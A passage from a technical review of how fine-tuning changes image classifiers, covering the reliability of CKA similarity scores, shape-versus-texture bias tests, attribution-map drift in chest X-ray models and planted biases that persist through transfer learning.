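| ResNet-50 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.749 |

Fine-tuning on fruit images caused by far the largest change in every network, although recognising fruit is an object task like ImageNet's. Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues conclude that image similarity matters more than task similarity. That would support the view that networks fine-tuned on medical images lose object concepts because those images differ from ImageNet's.

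The fruit results are seriously confounded, however, because the learning rate was 0.001 for fruit and 0.0001 for animals and scenes. The higher rate moves the weights further at each step, which could by itself account for much of the difference. The comparison between animals and scenes is fairer because both used the lower rate. Scenes caused larger changes than animals in DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, but slightly smaller ones in VGG19. Scenes differ from ImageNet in both images and task, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

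To see what individual filters responded to, Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues cropped each image around the point where a filter was most active, then averaged the crops for each class. They also made heatmaps for single images. In ResNet-50, one filter in layer 25 was most active on an onion before fine-tuning and on the background afterwards. After fine-tuning, filters in higher layers of ResNet-50 and VGG19 also responded to the change in colour between a fruit and the white background.

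Neither "object" nor "texture" describes these changes well. Every fruit has the same white background, so the background colour alone can't help the network distinguish an onion from a raspberry. But filters that respond to the border between fruit and background may encode the fruit's shape, which a count of Broden labels would probably miss. The evidence is a handful of example filters, and the study doesn't report how many others behaved the same way.

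As with the paintings, early layers stayed closer to the pretrained network than late ones did, across all three networks and tasks. The two measures usually agreed, with an average correlation of 0.83, but the standard deviation was 0.43. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, they must have agreed poorly in some cases.

### The reliability of similarity scores

A single image can dominate a CKA score. If only the blank wall moves in the original four-image example, CKA between the original layer and the altered copy falls from 1 towards 0.47 as the wall moves further away, even though the other three images stay where they were. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving any subset of images far enough can lower CKA in this way. When one image out of n moves, the limit is proportional to 1/(n − 1), so it is close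 to zero for a typical test set of thousands.

They also tested changes that make no practical difference. In the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, they shifted the activations for some of the images in a direction that kept the classes apart. CKA fell almost to zero, but one linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy. In another experiment, they retrained a network so that a grid of the CKA scores between its layers resembled a Christmas tree, a carrot or a sword. Accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% originally.

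A high CKA score for an early layer is only weak evidence that fine-tuning preserved its filters. Davari and colleagues compared three networks with the same design: one trained on CIFAR-10, one trained on the same images with random labels, and an untrained one with random weights. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, but their filters looked completely different.

Ding and colleagues found a related problem in BERT, a language model. They deleted directions from its last layer, starting with those along which activations varied least, until the measured difference from the original layer exceeded that between two BERT models trained from different random weights. With CKA, this took deleting 97% of the directions, which reduced a linear probe's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. With Procrustes distance,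 it took deleting about 85%, which reduced accuracy to 70%.

The same could happen in a retinal network. If microaneurysms cause only small variations in a layer's activations, fine-tuning could add or remove a detector for them with almost no effect on CKA. Whitening would give low-variance directions more weight, but this has a drawback. Ding and colleagues also tested a measure that weights these directions more heavily, and two BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights scored as further apart than distant layers of the same model.

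Linear CKA is also inflated when there are few images. If two layers have p units each and their activations are random and unrelated, their score on n images averages roughly p/(p + n). For layers of 512 units and 366 retinal photographs, that is about 0.58. Units in real networks are correlated, which usually makes the bias smaller, but a score of 0.6 from a small medical collection could still reflect very little real similarity.

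Given these objections, a CKA of 0.77 can't be read as 77% of the features surviving, and scores from studies with different images or layer sizes aren't comparable. But the finding that later layers change more doesn't depend on CKA alone. On the paintings, the overlap between top images showed the same trend, and Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues found it with two other measures. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures rather than rejecting CKA, and relating each result to the kind of similarity it captures.

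### Whether late layers still change most

Late layers still change most in some recent vision models, but not in all of them. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) compares each of the 12 blocks of a vision transformer before and after fine-tuning on brain scans, for four methods of pretraining without labels. Similarity, measured by CKA, declined with depth, but more gradually when the task involved mild cognitive impairment than when it was to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. One method, VCR-JEPA, in which the network learns to predict features of hidden parts of a scan, preserved the pretrained geometry in deeper blocks than the other three did. Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation*, found that networks adapt differently depending on whether their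 pretraining used labels.

The middle layers of a transformer can also change a good deal. In *Objectives Matter*, Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023) compared a masked autoencoder, a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden patches of ImageNet photographs, with MoCo-V3, a transformer pretrained to match two altered views of the same photograph. The two models' attention layers were very different at first. After fine-tuning for classification, the masked autoencoder's attention layers closely resembled MoCo-V3's, especially in blocks 3 to 10 of 12.

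Shekhar and colleagues point out that CKA alone can't show how the features changed, so they also trained linear probes. Before fine-tuning, a probe using features from every block was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than one using only the last block. After fine-tuning, adding the earlier blocks didn't improve accuracy, so information about the classes had evidently become available in the last block.

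Llama 3.2 Vision, a model that takes both images and text, is an exception to the usual trend. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) fine-tuned it to estimate the depth of floodwater in photographs. The model has 40 decoder layers, which combine information from the image with text. CKA was 0.852 in layer 8, fell to a minimum of 0.395 in layer 17, and rose to 0.725 by layer 30. The last layers of such a model prepare the words of its answer, and fine-tuning may have changed this step less than it changed how the model uses the image.

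High CKA scores are also harder to interpret in transformers. Each step only adds to its input, so much of a layer's activation comes unchanged from earlier layers. Järve and colleagues warn that this can raise CKA between layers, and that two layers with a high score may still encode different features.

When late layers change most, the new task may not be the reason. In *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, Goerttler and Obermayer (2022) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from random weights, and its later layers moved furthest from their starting state. This is partly expected, because changes in earlier layers carry through to later ones. The retinal study labelled units only in the network's last stage, where large changes are likely after almost any fine-tuning.

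Goerttler and Obermayer also fine-tuned networks pretrained on CIFAR-10. The early layers hardly changed on more CIFAR-10 images with correct labels. They changed more on photographs of house numbers, and most when the labels were random. Even on CIFAR-10 images, random labels left the network closer to its original random state than to its pretrained state.

This result complicates using a retinal network fine-tuned on shuffled grades as a control. If that network lost its object units, the cause could be memorising random labels rather than the unfamiliar photographs. A better control might use the same photographs with a different task that the network can learn, such as telling left eyes from right eyes, which depends on the position of large structures such as the optic disc and not on small dots. If the network still lost its object units and gained "dotted" ones, the usefulness of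 dots for grading could not explain the change.

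## Encoding a texture and relying on it

If that control clearly showed that only the network that learned to grade retinopathy gained "dotted" units, learning to grade would explain the units. Only a test of the network's answers, however, could show whether its grades depend on them. Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether ImageNet networks rely more on texture or on shape, and part of the disagreement is over what "texture" means.

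### Three meanings of texture

In a count of labels, a texture unit is one whose best match is a word such as "dotted" or "meshed".

Tests of what a network prefers usually define texture by its statistics. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a photograph filled with bottles counts as a texture but a single bottle doesn't. Style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another, uses a similar idea. It measures how strongly pairs of channels in a pretrained network respond together and averages this over the whole image, which keeps the patterns but discards their positions.

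Researchers who remove texture from images usually take "texture" to mean fine surface detail. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) count repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and small surface details as texture, and remove them by smoothing the image.

Whether a microaneurysm counts as a texture depends on which of these definitions is used. A unit that detects one may get the texture label "dotted". A single dot hardly changes the statistics of a whole photograph, so it isn't a texture in the sense used for style transfer. But it is a fine detail that strong smoothing would erase. A claim that a retinal network relies on texture could therefore be true under one definition and false under another.

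### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture from the images. ImageNet networks recognised silhouettes and line drawings much less well than people did. But the networks might have done worse because such images look very different from the photographs they were trained on.

They therefore made images in which shape and texture disagree. Using style transfer, they combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 texture images, which gave 1,280 test images in 16 categories. One shows a cat with an elephant's skin, and a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%. The score for a network or a person is

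shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and N_texture the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four ImageNet networks scored far lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. One likely reason is that local patterns are often enough to classify ImageNet images. BagNet-9, a version of ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from windows of 9 by 9 pixels, had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images.

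To test this explanation, Geirhos and colleagues gave each ImageNet image the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The network started from ImageNet weights, so this was fine-tuning, though with an unusually long run and high learning rate. It shifted the network away from texture because texture was useless for the target task.

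In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) also traced the preference for texture to the training data rather than the convolutional design. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

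Much of the effect came from augmentation, the random alteration of training images. The usual method crops each image at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area, so an object's outline is often incomplete. A ResNet-50 trained with random crops had a shape bias of 19.5%, compared with 28.4% for one trained with central crops. Adding colour distortion, blur and noise to random-crop training raised the score to 36.1%, and keeping at least 64% of the image in every crop raised it to 48.7%. With more frequent alterations and three times as much training, it reached 62.2%, although accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

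A study of fine-tuning should therefore check whether augmentation changed along with the task. If developers crop retinal photographs more tightly than the ImageNet images were cropped in pretraining, the network might shift towards texture regardless of what it is learning to grade.

### Information that the answer doesn't use

A network can encode shape well and still classify images mostly by texture. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on the layers of ImageNet networks to identify either the shape or the texture of each cue-conflict image. On AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the probes identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time (chance was 6.25%). Yet AlexNet, trained in the same way, had a shape bias of only 37.5%, so texture influenced its answers more than shape did, even though texture was harder to decode from that layer.

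Counting units can mislead in the other direction. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (*Shape or Texture*, 2021) estimated how many units encode shape and how many encode texture. They used style transfer to repaint photographs of single objects in five textures, then compared pairs of images showing either the same object in two textures or two kinds of object in the same texture. If a unit's activations on the two images rise and fall together across many pairs, the unit must be responding to what the images share. If the activations follow a bell curve, their correlation ρ gives a lower limit on the information they share, −½ log(1 − ρ²). The researchers summed the correlations across a layer and converted the totals into numbers of units.

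The last stage of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, of which an estimated 692 are texture units, 349 are shape units and 1,007 are neither. Network dissection, a different method, found only 499 texture units, but both methods generally found more of them in networks limited to small windows of the image.

A network with twice as many texture units may not rely on texture twice as much, because its reliance also depends on how heavily the final layer weights each unit. Suppose the final layer adds up 90 texture units, each with a weight of 0.01, and 10 shape units, each with a weight of 1. If every unit has an activation of 1, texture contributes 0.9 to the score and shape contributes 10.

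### Backgrounds and ratios

The cue-conflict score depends heavily on how the test images look. Style transfer covers the whole image with the new texture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (Wolff and Wolff, 2022) replaced the background with white without changing the network. The shape bias of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3%, and shrinking the object to half its size raised it to 87.7%.

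They also trained networks on simple artificial images and found that the preferred cue was usually the one that covered more pixels, whether shape, texture or colour. A white background isn't neutral either, because it removes texture but also sharpens the object's outline, as Wolff and Wolff acknowledge.

*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) adapts a test used with young children. The adapted test measures whether a network's activations for an image are closer to those for an image with the same shape or for one with the same texture. It doesn't require class names or discard any answers. With the original backgrounds, the activations of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 were closer to the shape match only about 2% of the time. On white backgrounds, they were closer to the shape match slightly more often than to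 the texture match, and the other networks showed a larger difference in the same direction.

A ResNet-50 with random weights also showed a fairly strong shape preference, so the test may partly measure how much the images overlap. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions to check this, every network still favoured shape more than half the time.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to the formula for shape bias in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that identifies them in 80% and 20%, even though the second network identifies each cue ten times as often. Shape bias can also rise just because a network has become worse at recognising textures.

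The formula also doesn't show how rarely networks recognise either cue. The usual scoring considers only the 16 test categories, even when the network's top choice is another class. When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 ImageNet classes, convolutional networks on average named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. People asked to identify the texture did so only 42% of the time.

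### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which shows shape and texture separately. It has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglass and clock, appear as white outlines on black. The other ten, such as strawberry and cheetah, appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

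For each cue, sensitivity is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct class in the network's full list of predictions. The score is 1 if the correct class is ranked first, 0.5 if it is second, and 0.01 if it is hundredth. The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so this test shows little of the strong texture preference found with cue conflict.

The difference between encoding a texture and relying on it matters for fine-tuning. The table compares ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, on the repainted images, or on both. The unit estimates come from Islam and colleagues, and the sensitivities come from Kim and colleagues. The shape bias scores in the first two rows come from Geirhos and colleagues, and those in the other rows come from Kim and colleagues.

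| Training | Shape units | Texture units | Shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 349 | 692 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Repainted images | 536 | 477 | 81% | – | – |
| Both together | – | – | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Both, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 376 | 640 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the network's shape bias from 37% to 23%, almost back to that of the ordinary network. But the network kept nearly three quarters of the shape sensitivity it had gained from its earlier training. Fine-tuning had mostly changed whether the network relied on shape or texture when the two conflicted, and had much less effect on its ability to recognise shapes.

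The estimated number of units can also be a poor predictor of behaviour. BagNet-9 has an estimated 276 shape units, not many fewer than ResNet-50's 349, but its shape sensitivity is 0.05, compared with 0.56 for ResNet-50. Most of the units counted as shape units may respond to small pieces of contour that both networks can detect.

REFINED-BIAS measures shape and texture on different categories, so the two scores aren't on exactly the same scale. Kim and colleagues chose categories in which one cue clearly dominates, and with more ambiguous categories the benefits of shape-focused training were no longer statistically significant. They also judged the test partly by whether it gave the results they expected from each kind of training, which assumes those expectations were right.

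### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that when cues conflict, a network can follow one because it is prominent, even if the network could manage without it. They removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each image for a fifth of a second.

To remove texture, the researchers used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves edges. To remove global shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares, which are about 75 pixels wide. To remove local shape, they shuffled a 6-by-6 grid of squares about 37 pixels wide. They removed colour by converting images to greyscale.

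The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

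The standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three quarters without local shape. A network can therefore have about twice as many texture units as shape units and still keep most of its accuracy when most of the fine texture is gone. Modern training, with more varied augmentation, made the same architecture much less dependent on local shape.

The 80% figure probably understates reliance on texture, since most of the photographs were those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing local shape reduced accuracy more than removing texture did in 88% of the classes.

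These results conflict with the cue-conflict test less than the two papers' titles suggest. In both papers, the standard ResNet-50 did not need an object's overall outline. The papers differ mainly in what they call the smaller features it used instead. Burgert and colleagues point out that style transfer also copies contours and parts of objects, so an elephant "texture" may include pieces of an elephant's shape. Some of what Geirhos and colleagues counted as texture may be what Burgert and colleagues call local shape.

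Removing a cue also tests only whether the network can classify images accurately without it. If the network can identify a dog from either its fur or its ears, removing one may reduce accuracy only slightly, even though the network normally uses both.

### Disputes over cue removal

Shuffling creates artificial lines where the squares meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these lines by drawing them on unshuffled images. With an 8-by-8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 0.54, while full shuffling reduced it to 0.07. With a 4-by-4 grid, the score was 0.81 with the lines alone and 0.55 with full shuffling. The lines evidently explain only part of the drop, though they also interrupt real contours. Burgert and colleagues did not report this control for the 6-by-6 grid in their main comparison.

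Kim and colleagues criticise the method on three grounds. They argue that smoothing leaves some low-level texture behind, which Burgert and colleagues concede. Their objection that the method still relies on ratios is weaker, because Burgert and colleagues report each cue separately and every network had an original accuracy of about 86% or more. Finally, they found that the method didn't detect the expected shift towards shape in networks whose training encouraged it. But a network that has learned to use more cues may cope better when one is removed, so a smaller loss from shuffling could be a real effect of the training.

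*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious problem. A large drop in accuracy may mean that a network relies on the suppressed cue, or that the alteration destroyed more of the information that distinguishes the categories. For example, cutting an image into 36 squares and shuffling them may remove more of that information than smoothing the image does.

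They therefore tried to compare alterations that do equal damage. They described each image with a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their damage score is

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

If J falls from 2 to 1.5, for example, the damage score is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues removed texture with a Gaussian blur and shape with a smooth warp of the image. At similar damage scores, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy after blurring than after warping. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

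Their result depends on whether the hand-designed features capture the information a network could use. They found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but these don't settle that question. They also changed both alterations. A warp bends an object but leaves its small parts mostly intact, whereas a 6-by-6 shuffle cuts through them. A Gaussian blur weakens edges more than a bilateral filter does, so it also removes some shape.

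Jiang and colleagues give good reason not to compare 80% and 28% directly. But their own comparison doesn't show which cue matters more, and the answer may always depend on how researchers separate texture from small shapes.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Unlike cue conflict, cue removal works on any kind of image. Burgert and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50 networks trained on 15 collections. To compare collections with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy:

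relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

A score of 1 means that the alteration cost nothing, and 0 means that the network was reduced to guessing.

| Images | Training in the main comparison | Loss without shape | Loss without texture | Loss without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (5 collections) | ImageNet from scratch; the other four fine-tuned from ImageNet | Largest | Very small | Small |
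| Medical images (5 collections) | From scratch | Smaller than for photographs | Moderate for tissue and blood cells; small for retinas and skin | Large for most, except greyscale chest X-rays |
| Satellite and aerial images (5 collections) | From scratch | Smaller than for photographs | Large for all five | Considerable |

In their summary, photographic models rely most on shape, medical models rely most on colour, and satellite models rely more on texture than the other two groups do. But most of the photographic models were fine-tuned, and none of the medical or satellite models were. The main comparison therefore mixes the effect of the images with the effect of pretraining, and its medical and satellite results are not direct evidence about fine-tuning.

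In a supplement, Burgert and colleagues also trained the photographic models from scratch and fine-tuned ImageNet networks on the medical and satellite collections. The photographic models trained from scratch depended more on colour and texture than the fine-tuned ones. For the medical and satellite collections, the overall patterns were much the same with either method. Fine-tuned satellite models lost up to 7% more performance than those trained from scratch when shape was removed, and up to 20% less when texture or colour was removed. Among the medical models, pretraining increased dependence on shape for blood cells and on texture for tissue.

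Pretraining evidently has some lasting effect, but the target images appear to matter more. The supplement still doesn't measure change during fine-tuning, because it compares two finished networks with different starting points.

RetinaMNIST, one of the medical collections, consists of retinal photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy. Removing texture had relatively little effect on the network trained on them from scratch, and Burgert and colleagues report no marked change for the fine-tuned version. This is the closest test of the claim that retinal networks rely on texture, and the results are evidence against it.

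This evidence is weak, however. The network trained from scratch graded only 57.5% of the photographs correctly, and its average accuracy across the grades was 44.5%. The photographs were also only 224 pixels wide, so some microaneurysms may have disappeared before any smoothing.

### Testing a retinal grader

Cue conflict can't be applied directly to a network that grades retinopathy, because retinas all have much the same layout and the grades differ in their lesions, not in having their own shapes or textures. Using style transfer to give a healthy retina the style of a diseased one might add marks that look like bleeding, so the network could reasonably choose a more severe grade without being biased towards texture. Ordinary cue-conflict images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, wouldn't work either, because the network can only output a grade.

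The three-image test by Tartaglini and colleagues would work on a retinal network because it doesn't use the network's classes. But it would show how the network represents images of cats and elephants, not what determines the grade it gives a retinal image.

Cue removal requires only retinal photographs and their correct grades. Suppose a network that assigns one of five grades is 73% accurate on the original photographs and 60% accurate on smoothed ones. With chance at 20%, its relative accuracy is (60 − 20)/(73 − 20), or 0.75. But if half the photographs show healthy eyes, a network could score 50% by grading every eye as healthy. Using that as the baseline lowers the relative accuracy to (60 − 50)/(73 − 50), or 0.43, so a retinal study would have to choose its baseline carefully.

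Smoothing might also erase microaneurysms, so a drop in accuracy afterwards wouldn't be enough to show that the network relies on texture. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by using experts' outlines of the lesions to smooth everything except the lesions in one set of photographs and only the lesions in another. If accuracy fell only in the second set, the network would depend on small objects that can be described only as textures with Broden's labels.

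A study could measure the effect of fine-tuning by running the same test on a linear probe and on the fully fine-tuned network. Because both would be tested with the same photographs and the same filter, the study would not have to put texture and shape on a common scale. If both networks scored well above the baseline before filtering, and the fine-tuned one lost a larger share of its accuracy afterwards, fine-tuning would have increased reliance on whatever the filter removed.

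## What fine-tuned models rely on

No published study appears to have run that comparison on a retinal network, and few have measured any network's reliance on shape or texture before and after fine-tuning. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from heatmaps, cues that researchers planted during pretraining, and networks in which they retrained only the final layer.

### Shape bias before and after fine-tuning

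The clearest before-and-after figures are for CLIP. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) adapted two of its base-sized transformers to ImageNet in several ways and ran the cue-conflict test on each version. One transformer cuts images into patches 32 pixels wide, and the other into patches 16 pixels wide.

| Method | What training changes | Shape bias, 32-pixel patches | Shape bias, 16-pixel patches |
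|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | Nothing | 57.5% | 47.3% |
| Standard fine-tuning | The image encoder and a classification head | 40.1% | 34.5% |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | Both encoders, by matching images with class names | 56.1% | 44.8% |
| CoOp | The text prompt around each class name | 54.9% | 47.2% |
| Tip-Adapter | A small module added to the frozen model | 57.9% | 48.7% |

Standard fine-tuning shifted both networks' answers towards texture, by 17 and 13 percentage points. Contrastive fine-tuning on the same ImageNet images caused hardly any shift, so the images alone can't explain it. Tu and colleagues suspect that the link between images and text protects shape bias, and that standard fine-tuning breaks that link.

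This result is a problem for inferring behaviour from concept labels. Crabbé and colleagues found that in CLIP-style networks fine-tuned on ImageNet, the dominant direction moved away from textures such as "meshed" and towards scenes. If both findings hold for the same networks, their concept labels and their answers moved in opposite directions.

The cue-conflict score also depends on image size. Tu and colleagues compared versions of one network fine-tuned at 224 and 384 pixels. The larger size raised accuracy on ImageNet, which is a broad task, from 83% to 85% but lowered shape bias from 45% to 33%. Shape bias fell at the larger size in all seven pairs they compared. A setting unrelated to the target task can evidently matter almost as much as fine-tuning itself.

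*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how widely a transformer spreads its attention over an image. Fine-tuning on satellite images of land use tended to broaden attention in the late blocks, while fine-tuning on pet breeds tended to narrow it. The proposed explanation is that land use appears as a texture covering the whole image, whereas a pet is a single object. But a high learning rate could override the pattern on the satellite images, so the direction of the change also depends on how the model is trained. Attention also shows only where a block gathers information, not which features it uses, so a network whose attention narrows to a cat could still be relying on the texture of its fur.

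### Chest X-rays before and after unfreezing

*When Fine-Tuning Changes the Evidence* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compares heatmaps, also called attribution maps, and defines "semantic drift" as a systematic change in them between a network with frozen features and the same network after full fine-tuning. The protocol and detailed figures are in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026), a position paper that appears to use the same experiment.

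Elangovan and Ting fine-tuned three ImageNet-pretrained convolutional networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They trained only the head for the first ten epochs, then every layer for the next ten at a tenth of the learning rate. Afterwards they compared the maps from epoch 8 with those from epoch 19.

Fine-tuning may correct a wrong answer, in which case the map ought to change. To exclude such cases, the researchers kept only the 2,430 of 3,354 images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs. They made maps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, rescaled each to the range 0 to 1, and marked every position above 0.2. They measured the overlap of the two marked areas by IoU and also calculated the correlation between the full maps, which needs no cutoff.

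| Network | IoU, LayerCAM | IoU, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |

Measured by IoU, InceptionV3's explanations changed least with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201's changed least with Grad-CAM++. All three networks ended with an AUROC above 0.99, so accuracy does not reveal these differences. Elangovan and Ting conclude that any claim that a network's explanations are stable must name the method that produced them.

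The ranking also depends on the measure, so their figures support an even more cautious conclusion. With either method, ranking the three networks by correlation reverses their order by IoU, and ResNet50V2 has the lowest IoU but the highest correlation.

One reason may be that IoU tends to be higher when the marked areas are large. Two unrelated masks have an expected IoU of about 0.67 if each covers 80% of an image, compared with 0.33 if each covers half. A network with diffuse maps could therefore seem stable even if their finer pattern had changed completely.

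The averages also give rare classes extra weight. Tuberculosis accounts for 4.2% of the test images but 53% of the average. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3's lead over DenseNet201 is 0.078 in the weighted figures but 0.019 in the significance tests, which seem to leave out the weights. The ranking reverses with Grad-CAM++ regardless of the weighting, but the 0.019 lead with LayerCAM is close to a tie.

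The centre of each map moved by only 9% to 14% of the image's diagonal, which Elangovan and Ting interpret as a sign that the networks kept using the same anatomy. On images 224 pixels wide, that is still 29 to 44 pixels, enough to matter for a small lesion.

The experiment lacks a baseline for ordinary variation. Two heads trained on the same frozen features from different random starts would also produce somewhat different maps, and without that comparison an IoU of 0.7 could reflect a large change or almost none. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026), a study of text classifiers, compares attributions between successive epochs of fine-tuning to find when they settle. The same procedure on the X-ray networks would show how much the maps shift between epochs when little else is changing.

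### What an attribution map can show

Grad-CAM, the simpler method behind Grad-CAM++, shows why a changed map doesn't imply changed units. It calculates the map's value at position (i, j) as

M(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

where Aₖ is the activation map of unit k, and wₖ is how strongly the class score responds to that unit, averaged over all positions. If a linear head directly follows an average over positions, wₖ is proportional to the head's weight for the unit.

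Suppose unit 1 responds to the left lung and unit 2 to the right, and their weights are 1 and 0.1. The map highlights the left lung. If training swaps the weights, the map highlights the right lung, although neither unit has changed. Conversely, if a unit stops detecting the outline of a lesion and starts detecting the texture inside it, the map may still highlight the same area. In the X-ray experiment, the head kept training after the other layers were unfrozen, so the maps don't show whether the units changed or the head used them differently.

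A map also shows where a cue is without identifying it. A bright area over a microaneurysm could come from a network that detects single dots, one that detects dotted texture, or one that responds to a patch of red. This seriously limits the use of maps for telling whether a network relies on objects or textures, since both cues often occupy the same pixels.

Elangovan and Ting cite earlier work in which guided backpropagation, a popular saliency method, behaved like an edge detector whatever the network's weights were. Saliency maps can also shift when the network stays the same. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested classifiers on X-rays from other hospitals. In one collection, a DenseNet-121's maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings. A vision transformer's maps became more concentrated there for some findings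 and less for others, and these shifts did not show whether the decisions had become less reliable.

A network with a better-looking map of where it focuses can still be less accurate. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), a vision transformer with frozen layers and one with unfrozen layers focused on different regions of medical images. The frozen one scored higher on a measure of map quality but was 73.8% accurate, against 81.3% for the unfrozen one.

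An attribution map is most useful for suggesting what to test. If a network's maps highlight a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, a researcher has good reason to erase the marker and see whether the diagnosis changes. A change would be evidence that the network relies on the marker.

### Biases that survive fine-tuning

Adding a cue to an image is as direct a test of whether a network relies on it as erasing it. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to find out whether a cue learned in pretraining still affects a network after fine-tuning on images that never contain it.

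They begin with a linear classifier, for which the answer is easy to derive. The classifier multiplies an image x by weights w, and each training step changes w by a multiple of

(σ(w·x) − y) · x

where y is the correct answer, 0 or 1, and σ turns a score into a probability. The change always points along x, so the weight for a pixel that is zero in every target image never changes. Retinal photographs, for example, usually show a round retina on a black background. If such a classifier had learned in pretraining to respond to a yellow square in the corner, fine-tuning on photographs with perfectly black corners would leave that response intact.

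To test deep networks, Salman and colleagues then added a yellow square to some of the dog images in ImageNet, left the labels unchanged, and pretrained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset. They fine-tuned it on a range of other datasets without the square, then measured the share of correctly classified test images that the network got wrong once they added the square. Since the square might also cause errors by hiding part of the image, they compared the results with those of a network pretrained on unaltered ImageNet.

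The planted bias persisted on every target dataset when only the head was trained. It also persisted after full fine-tuning, though more weakly. With full fine-tuning, other architectures were less affected by it than the ResNet-18. Surprisingly, putting the square on more of the pretraining images made the pretrained network more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the fine-tuned one.

Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding the square at random to images of every target class, so that it no longer predicted the class. This did not fully work with frozen features, but it did with full fine-tuning, probably because training on images with the square taught the network to ignore it.

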